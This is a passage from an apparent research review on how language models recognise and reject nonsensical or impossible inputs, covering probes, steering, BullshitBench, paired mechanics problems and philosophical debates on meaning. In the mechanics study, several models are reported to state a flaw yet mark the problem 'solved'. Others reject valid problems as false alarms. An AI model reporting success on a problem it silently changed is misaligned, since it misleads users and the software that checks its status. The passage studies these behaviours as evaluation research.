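Lee also trained a linear probe at each layer on the activations just before Gemma began its answer. Lee kept all versions of a case in either the training set or the test set, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded statement. The probes' balanced accuracy rose from 50% at the input to 79% at layer 18 of 34. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or the words and letters in the statement scored no more than 54%.

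The probe therefore separated coherent from incoherent statements better than Gemma's own answers did. This suggests that some of the false alarms arise between recognising a flaw and choosing a label, perhaps because Gemma has learned to call anything puzzling a paradox. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples, while Gemma had only short definitions of the labels. There were also only 17 coherent statements. All were written as controls, so the probe may have picked up a difference in style between them and the philosophical cases, although the poor results of the word-based classifiers make an obvious difference unlikely.

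### Information that a model contains but may not use

A successful probe shows that a property can be extracted from the model's activations, but the model's later layers may not use it.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can end up with a direction that the model doesn't use. If the probe predicts a number by least squares, its weight on each main direction of variation in the activations is:

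weight = covariance with the property ÷ (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without this penalty, a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 gets a weight of 0.5. A nearly constant direction with an accidental covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10 and dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the two weights become about 0.48 and 0.01.

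Emneby and colleagues tested the consequences on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using people's birth years. They took a prompt about someone born in, for example, the 1920s and replaced its activation along the probe's direction with the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its answer should move towards the 1980s. The unregularised probe predicted the birth year most accurately, but swapping values along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A regularised probe predicted the year less accurately, but swapping values along its direction reduced the error to 7.1.

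This is mildly encouraging for difference vectors. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of covariance with the property. For two categories of equal size, that is the difference between their average activations, which Lepori and colleagues use as their vectors. But Emneby and colleagues also found that too strong a penalty made the direction less faithful to what the model uses, so this construction doesn't establish whether the vectors are faithful.

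Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap with a probe for truth in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They broke the activations into thousands of features and removed small groups of them while the model answered "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

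*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects. At some places in these models, a probe recovered little information about the count, but an intervention still changed the answer. A weak probe result in an early layer of Phi-2 therefore doesn't rule out that the layer helps process the anomaly.

### Changing the activations

In a first attempt at intervention, Lepori and colleagues multiplied a difference vector by 5 and added it to the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models with 2 and 3 billion parameters while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings. For a sentence about protecting a garden, the unmodified Gemma model produced "fence" or "net". With the vector for impossible events added, its completions included "song", "cloud" and "virus". For a sentence about feeding a child, the vector for inconceivable events produced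 "smile". As expected, average surprisal under the unmodified model was highest for completions steered towards inconceivable events, lower for impossible events and lowest for improbable ones.

But the steering often failed. Llama still produced "bat" and "club" for hitting a ball even with the inconceivable vector, and some of Gemma's completions contained stray formatting code. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They compared the steered text only with unsteered text, and adding any large vector may damage a model's output and so raise its surprisal. To show that the vector's direction matters, they would also need to compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

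Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used a random direction as a control in a study of impossible maths and code problems. Adding the direction that separates impossible from solvable problems made Mistral 7B treat solvable problems as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a random direction did. Subtracting it made the model treat impossible problems as valid more often. Results in three other models were more mixed. Strong steering often made the text degenerate, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for Qwen3 14B on maths.

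For anomalous sentences, three kinds of intervention would be informative:

- Swap the value along a difference vector between two sentences, and check whether the model's judgement changes. In the invented example above, the car sentence scores 14 and the cloud sentence 9. Adding (0.5, 1.5) to the cloud's activations changes them from (6, 1) to (6.5, 2.5), which also score 14, and leaves everything at right angles to the vector untouched. If the model uses this direction, it should become more willing to say that someone could clean a cloud.
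- Remove the direction, and check whether the model gets worse at telling possible from impossible events but not at unrelated tasks, such as choosing the right verb ending.
- Change the value gradually. Zhou (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, did this for verb bias, the tendency of a verb to occur with one sentence structure rather than another, and the edits shifted the structures that the model went on to prefer. Plausibility is graded too, so moving "stay awake for 5 hours" towards "5 years" in small steps should produce steadily more doubtful answers.

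Each test needs random directions for comparison and a check that the model still writes normally. A positive result would show that the direction influences the judgement, though other directions may do so as well. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may also encode the same information elsewhere in its activations.

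## Asking models nonsensical questions and setting them impossible problems

People who use a chatbot see only its answers, not its probabilities or internal states. Researchers can test those answers by asking a question that makes no sense or setting a problem that has no solution.

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published some questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, the model replied that they usually eat toast and fruit. It also gave a time for the world record for walking across the English Channel. Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind its words. Other researchers tried questions with a false premise, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which many people answer without noticing that it should be Noah. One GPT-3 model accepted the false premise 72% of the time,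 though later models did better.

A model that gives an answer like "toast and fruit" may have missed the problem with the question, or it may have detected the problem and answered anyway, because in its training text an answer usually follows a question. Hofstadter's questions therefore test only rejection, which means declining to treat a flawed input as valid, and not recognition, which means noticing the flaw.

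### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev wrote harder questions for a test called BullshitBench. They use real professional vocabulary and look like something an expert might ask. The project's page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* (2026), lists 40 questions about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics in the current version. Gostev used 13 techniques to make the questions nonsensical, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

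Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, gives the example of asking models how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the average length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model replied, "You can't meaningfully measure this." A Gemini model objected at first, but then defended both factors as good indicators of a team's engineering culture.

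Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply, and the score is the average of their grades:

- Green, 2 points: the reply clearly rejects the premise.
- Amber, 1 point: the reply points out a problem but still works with the premise.
- Red, 0 points: the reply treats the question as valid.

Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, published an analysis of 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of green replies ranged from 2% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, and Claude models took the top 11 places. Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. By September 2026, the leading models were near 95%, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. But newer models did not always do better. In May 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.5 gave 34 green replies, 39 amber and 27 red.

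More reasoning often didn't help, and in several model families it made the results worse. Some of the GPT-5.4 reasoning that Gostev read contained a brief doubt about the premise, followed by many paragraphs of attempts to solve the problem. Gostev suggests that training rewards models more for solving tasks than for recognising when a task has no solution. This is only a hypothesis, but the reasoning does show that a model can recognise a problem with the premise and still not reject it.

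### Noticing the nonsense or objecting to it

*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, published under a pseudonym, argues that the benchmark's scores measure willingness to object, although the project's charts call them detection rates. The grading instructions give 0 points to a reply that reinterprets the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. One question used the invented term "Fiduciary Intensity". Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that this wasn't a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this reply 0, the same score they would have given if the model had noticed nothing.

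The critique's author searched 8,000 replies for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found them in 194 of the 3,242 red replies, or 6%. The true share of red replies that objected is probably higher, because the same search found such phrases in only about a third of the green replies, all of which had objected clearly. If the search missed the same proportion of objections in the red replies, about 18% of them contained one. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" matched 25% of the red replies, but this is not good evidence that the models recognized the nonsense, because those words were more common in red replies than in green ones.

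The critique also attributes the poor results of reasoning to the grading. The judges have to consider whether a reply's answer outweighs its objection, which could put longer replies at a disadvantage. With more reasoning, replies from models other than Claude grew by an average of 155 characters and scored 0.037 points lower, while Claude's shrank by 47 characters and scored 0.043 points higher. But an extra 155 characters can hardly obscure an objection in a reply of about 4,000. Across all the models, changes in length and changes in score had a correlation of −0.38, so length accounts for only about 14% of the variation. Bias among the judges doesn't explain Claude's lead either, because the Claude judge graded Claude models slightly more harshly than the other two judges did.

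A good reply to the main objection, accepted even in the methodology critique, is that users see only the answer. If somebody asks about an invented medical treatment and receives detailed instructions for it, it doesn't help them that the model recognised the treatment as invented. BullshitBench scores are therefore a useful measure of rejection, even though they provide little evidence of recognition.

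A more serious weakness is that all 100 questions are supposed to be nonsense. A program that always replied that the question made no sense would probably get a nearly perfect score. Some of the questions may also be less nonsensical than intended. For example, a statistician could collect data on indentation and variable names and estimate how well each predicts the frequency of releases. The result would probably be worthless, but the question is not absurd in the way that asking what fried eggs eat is. A fairer test needs both provably impossible problems and valid versions of the same problems.

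### Mechanics problems with solvable twins

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, built such a test from 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In one pair, a 7.8-metre beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. Heavy loads towards the right lift the left end by 3.49 millimetres. The valid version includes a gauge reading of 3.49 millimetres upward at that end. The flawed version is identical except that the gauge shows 2.84 millimetres downward, which contradicts the other data.

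There are six pairs of each of these types:

| Problem | What makes the flawed version impossible |
|---|---|
| Steel beam over two spans | The load is greater than the beam can carry before it collapses |
| Beam on a bed that only pushes | A gauge shows the lifted end moving down |
| Curved strip, clamped at both ends | The curve is too shallow to snap through |
| Spinning turbine disk | The speed is above the one at which the disk bursts |
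| Disk fitted tightly on a shaft | The problem describes the fit as tight after a test has loosened it |

Two independent methods solved every problem, and their answers had to agree to within one part in a million. A third program checked three of the five types, including every flaw in them. The flaws are therefore far more certain than the labels in most collections of anomalous sentences.

Yang and Wang gave both versions to 14 models without warning them that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer.

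Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected only two. (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are versions of Claude.) Models that were better at solving problems tended to reject more flawed ones, but there were large exceptions. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but Opus 4.8 rejected only seven of the flawed problems, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

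The valid version of a flawed problem helps explain why a model misses the flaw. A model that can't calculate how the beam moves can't notice that the gauge is wrong, so the fairest comparison uses only the pairs whose valid version the model solved.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 30) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Pairs with both | Rejection rate where the model solved the valid twin |
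|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 93% |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 22 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 6% |

Opus 4.8 solved most of the valid problems but rejected the flawed versions of only a fifth of those it solved. An inability to do the mechanics therefore can't explain most of its failures.

### Stating the flaw and reporting success

Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version but reported the original as "solved". In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside and calculated how far the end would lift.

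Eight of the 11 corrections ignored the contradictory gauge in this way. Two used the largest load the beam could carry instead of the impossible one, and one treated the supposedly tight fit as loose. The remaining reply, from Opus 5, stated that the load was too great but returned a number that matches no possible state of the beam.

Many engineers would probably welcome most of these replies. Gauges sometimes give wrong readings, and a colleague who spotted one might well ignore it and explain why. The problem is the status, because a program that checks only that field would receive numbers marked "solved" with no indication that they answer a different problem. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part that software is most likely to read.

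Yang and Wang sorted the failures of all 14 models into three types:

- Noted: the reply states the flaw but still reports success.
- Misjudged: the reply makes a check that should reveal the flaw, but draws the wrong conclusion. Sonnet 5 did this on 14 problems. For the beam, it took the downward gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed on the bed.
- Unexamined: the reply neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it, which happened in 21 of Haiku 4.5's replies.

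Opus 4.8 failed 23 times, with eight replies classed as noted, six as misjudged and nine as unexamined. In five of the eight noted replies, it still gave numbers for the impossible situation, such as the stress left in a beam that would already have collapsed. Those numbers are useless to the reader, so this is worse than correcting the problem, which would give a useful answer with the wrong label.

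Yang and Wang also used 20 pairs of standard textbook problems, which were easier to solve. Among the seven models that were best at the harder problems, 25 of the 43 failures on these easier pairs were unexamined, compared with none of the 13 failures on the harder ones. This may be because the harder calculations expose the contradiction, while a model can apply a textbook formula without encountering it. But the two sets also contain different kinds of flaws, so difficulty may not be the cause.

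Two AI models sorted these replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, but they could have made the same mistakes. The 11 corrections are more certain, because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the correct answers to the corrected problems.

### Why false alarms must count

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the clearest example of false alarms (rejections of valid inputs). It rejected ten flawed problems, more than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5, but it also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones. The only reason it gave for any rejection was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so none of its ten apparently correct rejections were based on the flaw.

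Balanced accuracy, here averaged over flawed and valid problems, exposes this:

gpt-oss-120b: (10/30 + 16/30) ÷ 2 = 43%

A model that rejected everything would score 50%, as would one that rejected nothing. In a later run, Opus 4.8 rejected nine flawed problems and no valid ones:

Opus 4.8: (9/30 + 30/30) ÷ 2 = 65%

Opus 4.8 rejected one fewer problem than gpt-oss-120b, but its rejections were much more informative. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times in the first round and named the actual flaw in 275 of those cases.

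False alarms matter even more in practice, where most problems are valid. Suppose that ten of 1,000 problems are flawed, and that a model rejects 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the valid ones. It will reject nine flawed problems and about 50 valid ones, so only about 15% of its rejections will be correct. An engineer might soon ignore such warnings.

Balanced accuracy counts accepting a valid problem as correct even if the model then solves it wrongly. Gpt-oss-120b solved none of the 25 separate valid problems. The strictest measure is joint success, the number of pairs in which a model solves the valid version and rejects the flawed one. A model can't improve that number by rejecting or accepting everything.

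### Different days and different answer formats

In the first round, Opus 5 seemed much better than Opus 4.8 at rejecting flawed problems. On the 21 pairs reserved for this comparison, Opus 5 alone rejected the flawed problem in 15 cases and Opus 4.8 alone in one. If the models were equally good, each of these 16 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

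2 × (1 + 16) ÷ 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.0005

Yang and Wang started a second round about a day later, and the difference almost disappeared. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but this time it rejected 12. On the 21 reserved pairs the split was only two to none, which coin tosses would produce half the time. The prompts and the reported version of the model were the same, and Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems. Its provider may have changed something, or its behaviour may vary a great deal. A low p-value doesn't protect against either possibility, because the test assumes that the model will behave the same way next time. The difference between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 persisted, but on only ten pairs.

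The answer format also had a large effect. Yang and Wang gave four models the same problems again, but replaced the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a reason and the type of defect, chosen from a list. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. Opus 5's rejections rose from 12 to all 30, and Sonnet 5's rose from none to 15 of the 16 problems it had attempted in both formats. "Cannot solve" may have been a poor description of what Opus 5 was doing, since it could solve a corrected version. But the change can't only have affected how the models reported flaws. Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of its first-round failures, and it too now rejected all 30, so the list of defects probably prompted some checking.

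With the new format, Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 valid problems instead of 29, and Sonnet 5 solved seven instead of 11 and raised two false alarms. Joint successes rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5 but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5, which had already been rejecting nearly every flawed problem. In an earlier test on nine pairs, Yang and Wang had combined the new format with an explicit warning, and GPT-5.5's joint successes fell from seven to four. A prompt that makes one model more reliable can therefore make another less useful, and a researcher who tested only flawed problems would miss this.

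### Impossible tasks among irrelevant numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers as a distraction. In the title example, someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking because the distance was so short, even though the car has to be there too.

The 1,145 tasks in their test all contain something impossible, surrounded by details that invite a calculation. There are four kinds:

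- The tool lacks a necessary property, as when someone carries water in a slotted spoon.
- The setting prevents the tool from working, as when someone uses a lighter 50 metres under water.
- The task reverses time or requires an impossible body, as when someone buys umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- The task uses a lookalike where the rules require the real thing, as when someone pays with a photograph of banknotes.

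Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Success rates fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. However, these percentages don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept tasks on which a strong model had failed.

They also report that GLM-5.1 went along with the task 86.2% of the time even after recognising the trap. That figure is easy to misread, because it leaves out every reply that recognised the trap and declined. The published index is:

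complied after recognising ÷ (complied after recognising + recognised too late)

"Too late" means the reply mentioned the problem only after using the irrelevant numbers. The published rates are enough to add the successful replies back in, so the first three columns of figures below are percentages of all the tasks.

| Model | Recognised and declined | Recognised but complied | Recognised too late | Complied, as a share of all replies that recognised the trap | Published index |
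|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 17% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 10.1 | 28% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 7.0 | 56% | 86% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 12.0 | 53% | 66% |

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each recognised the trap in 77% to 80% of tasks and differed mainly in what they did next. MiniMax-M2.7 recognised it in only about 45%, so much of its poor result comes from missing the trap. A reader who saw only the success rates would think that GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 had the same problem to different degrees.

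Wu and colleagues then returned to tasks on which four models had recognised the trap but complied anyway. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, which is good evidence that they had the necessary knowledge. Telling the models about the trap worked equally well, but this is weaker evidence because it gives away the answer.

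Telling the models to check first whether the task was feasible also improved the results of the two models that received this instruction. But the test contains no feasible tasks, so it can't measure how often the instruction would lead models to call a feasible task impossible. Yang and Wang's results suggest that this is a real risk.

### Why recognition may not lead to rejection

If a model's reply states a flaw in a problem, the model clearly had information about that flaw when it produced the reply. Models may also recognise flaws that they never mention. Du and Hu, whose steering experiments made some models treat solvable problems as invalid, looked for this unstated recognition in 11 open-weight models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their impossible problems included the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined, and a line of code that treats the number 1 as text. Some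 models answered such problems as though nothing were wrong.

A single direction in the models' activations, measured before they generated any text, separated impossible problems from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939, where guessing gives 0.5. Difficulty doesn't explain this well, because the same method separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUC of only 0.61. The signal therefore differed from gpt-oss-120b's rejections, which concerned only how hard the problems were.

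Du and Hu then asked why this signal doesn't stop the models from answering. Chat models already have a way of refusing harmful requests, which earlier research had traced to a direction of its own. Du and Hu compared the two directions using their cosine:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The vertical bars denote a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.087, so the direction that signals an impossible problem is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to refusals of harmful requests.

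This may only reflect the difference between harm and impossibility as topics. Du and Hu therefore found a third direction, which separates replies that acknowledged an impossible problem from replies that simply answered it. Its average cosine with the recognition direction was 0.40, in a smaller set of models. Recognition seems to be only partly connected to the models' behaviour.

Base models already had the recognition signal before conversational training, which suggests that they acquired it from predicting text. Later training may not have taught them to act on it. However, Du and Hu studied only problems that break formal rules, and they tested none of the newest commercial models. GPT-6-Astra rejected such problems 30 times out of 30, which shows that a language model can be reliable on at least some of them.

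### Moore's paradox

A sentence can also be absurd without describing anything impossible. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who says it is raining presents themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore discussed such sentences in 1942.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on 200 Moore sentences. For each one they also wrote a sensible version, such as "It is raining, but that's okay", and a contradiction, such as "It is raining, but it isn't". They asked the models whether what a speaker called Robin had said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentences most often, the Moore sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording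 the sentences didn't make the models more willing to accept them, so the models weren't just rejecting a familiar string of words.

Zheng and colleagues then kept the sentence and changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that". This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to believing it. For models that reasoned before answering, the change raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points. Acceptance of the sensible sentences rose by only six points, and acceptance of sentences of Moore's type whose first half Robin hadn't read from the worksheet fell by four. The models were therefore responding to Robin's reading aloud, not just to the classroom setting.

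The models may have worked out what Robin must believe, or they may have remembered the paradox from philosophical writing, which also discusses exceptions such as reading aloud. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models were consistent as speakers and listeners. They asked each model what it would say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker might be in after saying something. If a listener reasons about a speaker, the two should be related as follows:

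L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

S(u | s) is the probability that the speaker would say u in situation s, P(s) is the probability of the situation before anyone speaks, and L(s | u) is the probability a listener assigns to the situation after hearing u. If S is zero for some situation, L must be zero too.

The models broke this rule. Suppose that Robin has evidence of rain but still believes that it isn't raining. As speakers, the models would say only that it wasn't raining, but as listeners they thought Robin might say Moore's sentence in this situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as something that follows from what speakers believe.

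The mismatch shows that the models' judgements as listeners don't come from their own behaviour as speakers, though those judgements may still sometimes depend on the speaker's beliefs. People may also interpret what others say in ways that don't match what they imagine they would say themselves. Without the same test on people, it is hard to know how much consistency to expect from a model.

### A scoring sheet

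A test of a chatbot should mix flawed items with their valid twins in random order and report the results separately. Researchers can measure rejection, false alarms and joint success from the status given in each reply. To measure recognition, someone must read the whole reply, because it can describe the flaw and still give the status as success. Ideally, several people should read at least a sample of the replies. Researchers should also repeat the test on different days and publish the exact wording of the possible answers.

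The last two columns contain Opus 4.8's results from Yang and Wang's second round, out of 30 pairs.

| Measure | What to count | "Cannot solve" offered | "Flawed" offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Valid items that the model solves | 24 | 19 |
| Recognition | Flawed items whose actual flaw the reply states, whatever the status | Not measured | Not measured |
| Rejection | Flawed items that the model declines to treat as valid | 9 | 30 |
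| False alarms | Valid items that the model rejects | 0 | 2 |
| Joint success | Pairs in which the model solves the valid item and rejects the flawed one | 8 | 19 |

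## Judging whether a result shows understanding or mimicry

Rejecting every flawed problem and solving every valid one earns a chatbot a perfect score, but doesn't establish that it understood the problems. Researchers usually draw conclusions about understanding from scores using one of two short arguments, one for models that pass and one for models that fail. Both arguments are logically valid, but the first premise of each is often false.

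### The argument from success

1. A model that tracks only surface form would fail these items.
2. This model passes them.
3. Therefore, this model tracks more than surface form.

Checking the first premise requires specifying which surface features the imagined model tracks. A model can learn many selectional restrictions from word statistics, and Kauf and colleagues concluded that such statistics separate possible events from impossible ones better than they separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose a simple model of word statistics gets 90% of pairs like the teacher and the laptop right, but only 50% of pairs like the nanny and the boy, which is no better than guessing. The first premise would then be false for the laptop pairs and true for the nanny pairs.

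A likelihood ratio measures how much a correct answer favours one explanation over another:

ratio = P(correct if the model tracks meaning) ÷ P(correct if it tracks only these statistics)

Suppose also that a model tracking meaning would get 95% of both kinds of pair right. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06 for a laptop pair and 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 for a nanny pair. If the items are independent, the ratios multiply. Ten correct answers in a row favour meaning by a factor of only 1.7 for laptop pairs, but by about 610 for nanny pairs.

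Even the factor of 610 is evidence only against that one model of word statistics, and a different shortcut might get all ten right. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two earlier cases in which a model relied on shortcuts. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added examples that negated one piece of the originals. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on how much the two sentences overlapped, and it scored well below chance when McCoy and colleagues wrote items in which overlap was misleading.

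A right answer can come from the wrong rule, so counting right answers is not enough to establish the second premise. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) classified 2,456 rules that people gave for abstract grid puzzles. Of these, 2,212 were the rules the designers intended, 122 were correct but unintended, and 122 were wrong. Models also found unintended rules, which mentioned objects much less often than the models' intended rules did. People's unintended rules showed no such drop, so people and models may take different kinds of shortcuts.

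### The argument from failure

1. A model that knew these events were impossible would show it in the measured response.
2. This model's response doesn't show it.
3. Therefore, this model doesn't know that the events are impossible.

The first premise is false for some models and measures. Lepori and colleagues found that models' probabilities were misleading for sentences like the one about a microscope that funded research, although a direction in the same models' activations classified such sentences correctly. Chatbots have also pointed out the flaw in a problem and still reported the problem as solved.

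Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test whether a model that answers wrongly has the relevant knowledge by asking the same question in other words, with other instructions and with different settings for how the model picks its next word. If any version produces the right answer, they count the knowledge as accessible and call the error a semantic illusion, citing the question about Moses. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty. Further paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so a conclusion that the model lacks the knowledge is always provisional.

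This check suits questions with many possible answers better than it suits judgements about anomalies. If a guess is right with probability g, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten paraphrases, its chance of getting at least one right by guessing is about 10%. For a yes-or-no question such as "Does this sentence make sense?", that chance is 99.9%, so almost any model would appear to have the knowledge if one correct answer were enough. A researcher testing anomalies should paraphrase both the anomalous sentence and its valid twin, and require more correct pairs than guessing would produce.

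People also fail to apply things they know. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and people correctly answer that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, many failed to answer that it gets colder. Participants averaged 71% correct, and GPT-5.2 averaged 87%. In a second group of 70, people tended to repeat their errors when they saw a question again, and some defended their wrong answers. Even so, the people who missed the soup question presumably knew that soup cools on a table.

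### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller make a more general argument, which would apply to a text-trained model whatever its score. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Someone who says "Open the window!" usually has an actual window in mind, and a listener understands by working out that intent. Because text contains only the expressions, they argue, a system that learns only from text cannot learn how they relate to intents, however much text it has.

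They illustrate this with two English speakers who live on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns from statistical patterns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. The octopus manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can send a vague compliment that has worked before. But when a bear attacks and the speaker asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything outside the messages.

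In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model never sees a program run, so they think it unreasonable to expect it to work out what a new program will do. They concede that some of the code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, which would give a suitably equipped model part of what is missing.

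When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that such a system would have nothing useful to say. This evidence isn't conclusive, because chatbots learn from more than raw text. Bender and Koller explicitly exclude from their argument systems whose training data include something beyond form, such as photographs paired with text or labels for how two sentences are related.

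Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference, the link between a word and what it stands for, doesn't determine meaning. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can think about perpetual motion machines although none can exist. People would recognise a glass postage stamp as a stamp, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text preserves many of these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Whether a particular model has learned them depends on its internal states, which can't be determined from its training data.

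Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that speakers need any contact with what they refer to. They imagine that Luke, who knows nothing else about Peano, reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete and repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's, but it still refers to Peano because a chain of usage leads from him to the sentence Luke read. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, it would refer to nobody. A language model's training text has the same kind of history as Luke's sentence, so the model's words may refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the necessary way.

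According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that researchers should settle whether models understand language or mimic it by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiment alone. The book also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

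No anomaly test could settle this dispute. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, even a model that fails every item may produce words that refer. If Bender and Koller are right, a perfect score doesn't show whether the model connects "laptop" with laptops, because everything in the test is text. The result matters more on Piantadosi and Hill's view, since the conceptual role of "laptop" includes the fact that people buy laptops and laptops can't buy anything. Whether passing is evidence of meaning therefore depends on one's theory of meaning. A test can still establish what the model's responses depend on, and every side could accept that finding.

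### World models and word classes

A model's responses might depend on a world model, which some researchers define as a record of states, such as which piece stands on which square of a game board. Lepori and colleagues argue that a world model must also represent the principles that govern how the world changes. For anomaly tests, a useful definition is knowledge of what can and cannot happen, and why. In a board game, this includes the rules that make some moves illegal as well as the positions of the pieces.

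By this definition, the laptop pairs and "chilling a drink using yesterday" provide little evidence about a world model. A model can get them right by learning that the subject of "bought" is usually a word for a person and that "using" is rarely followed by a word for a day. This sensitivity to word classes requires almost no information about laptops or days.

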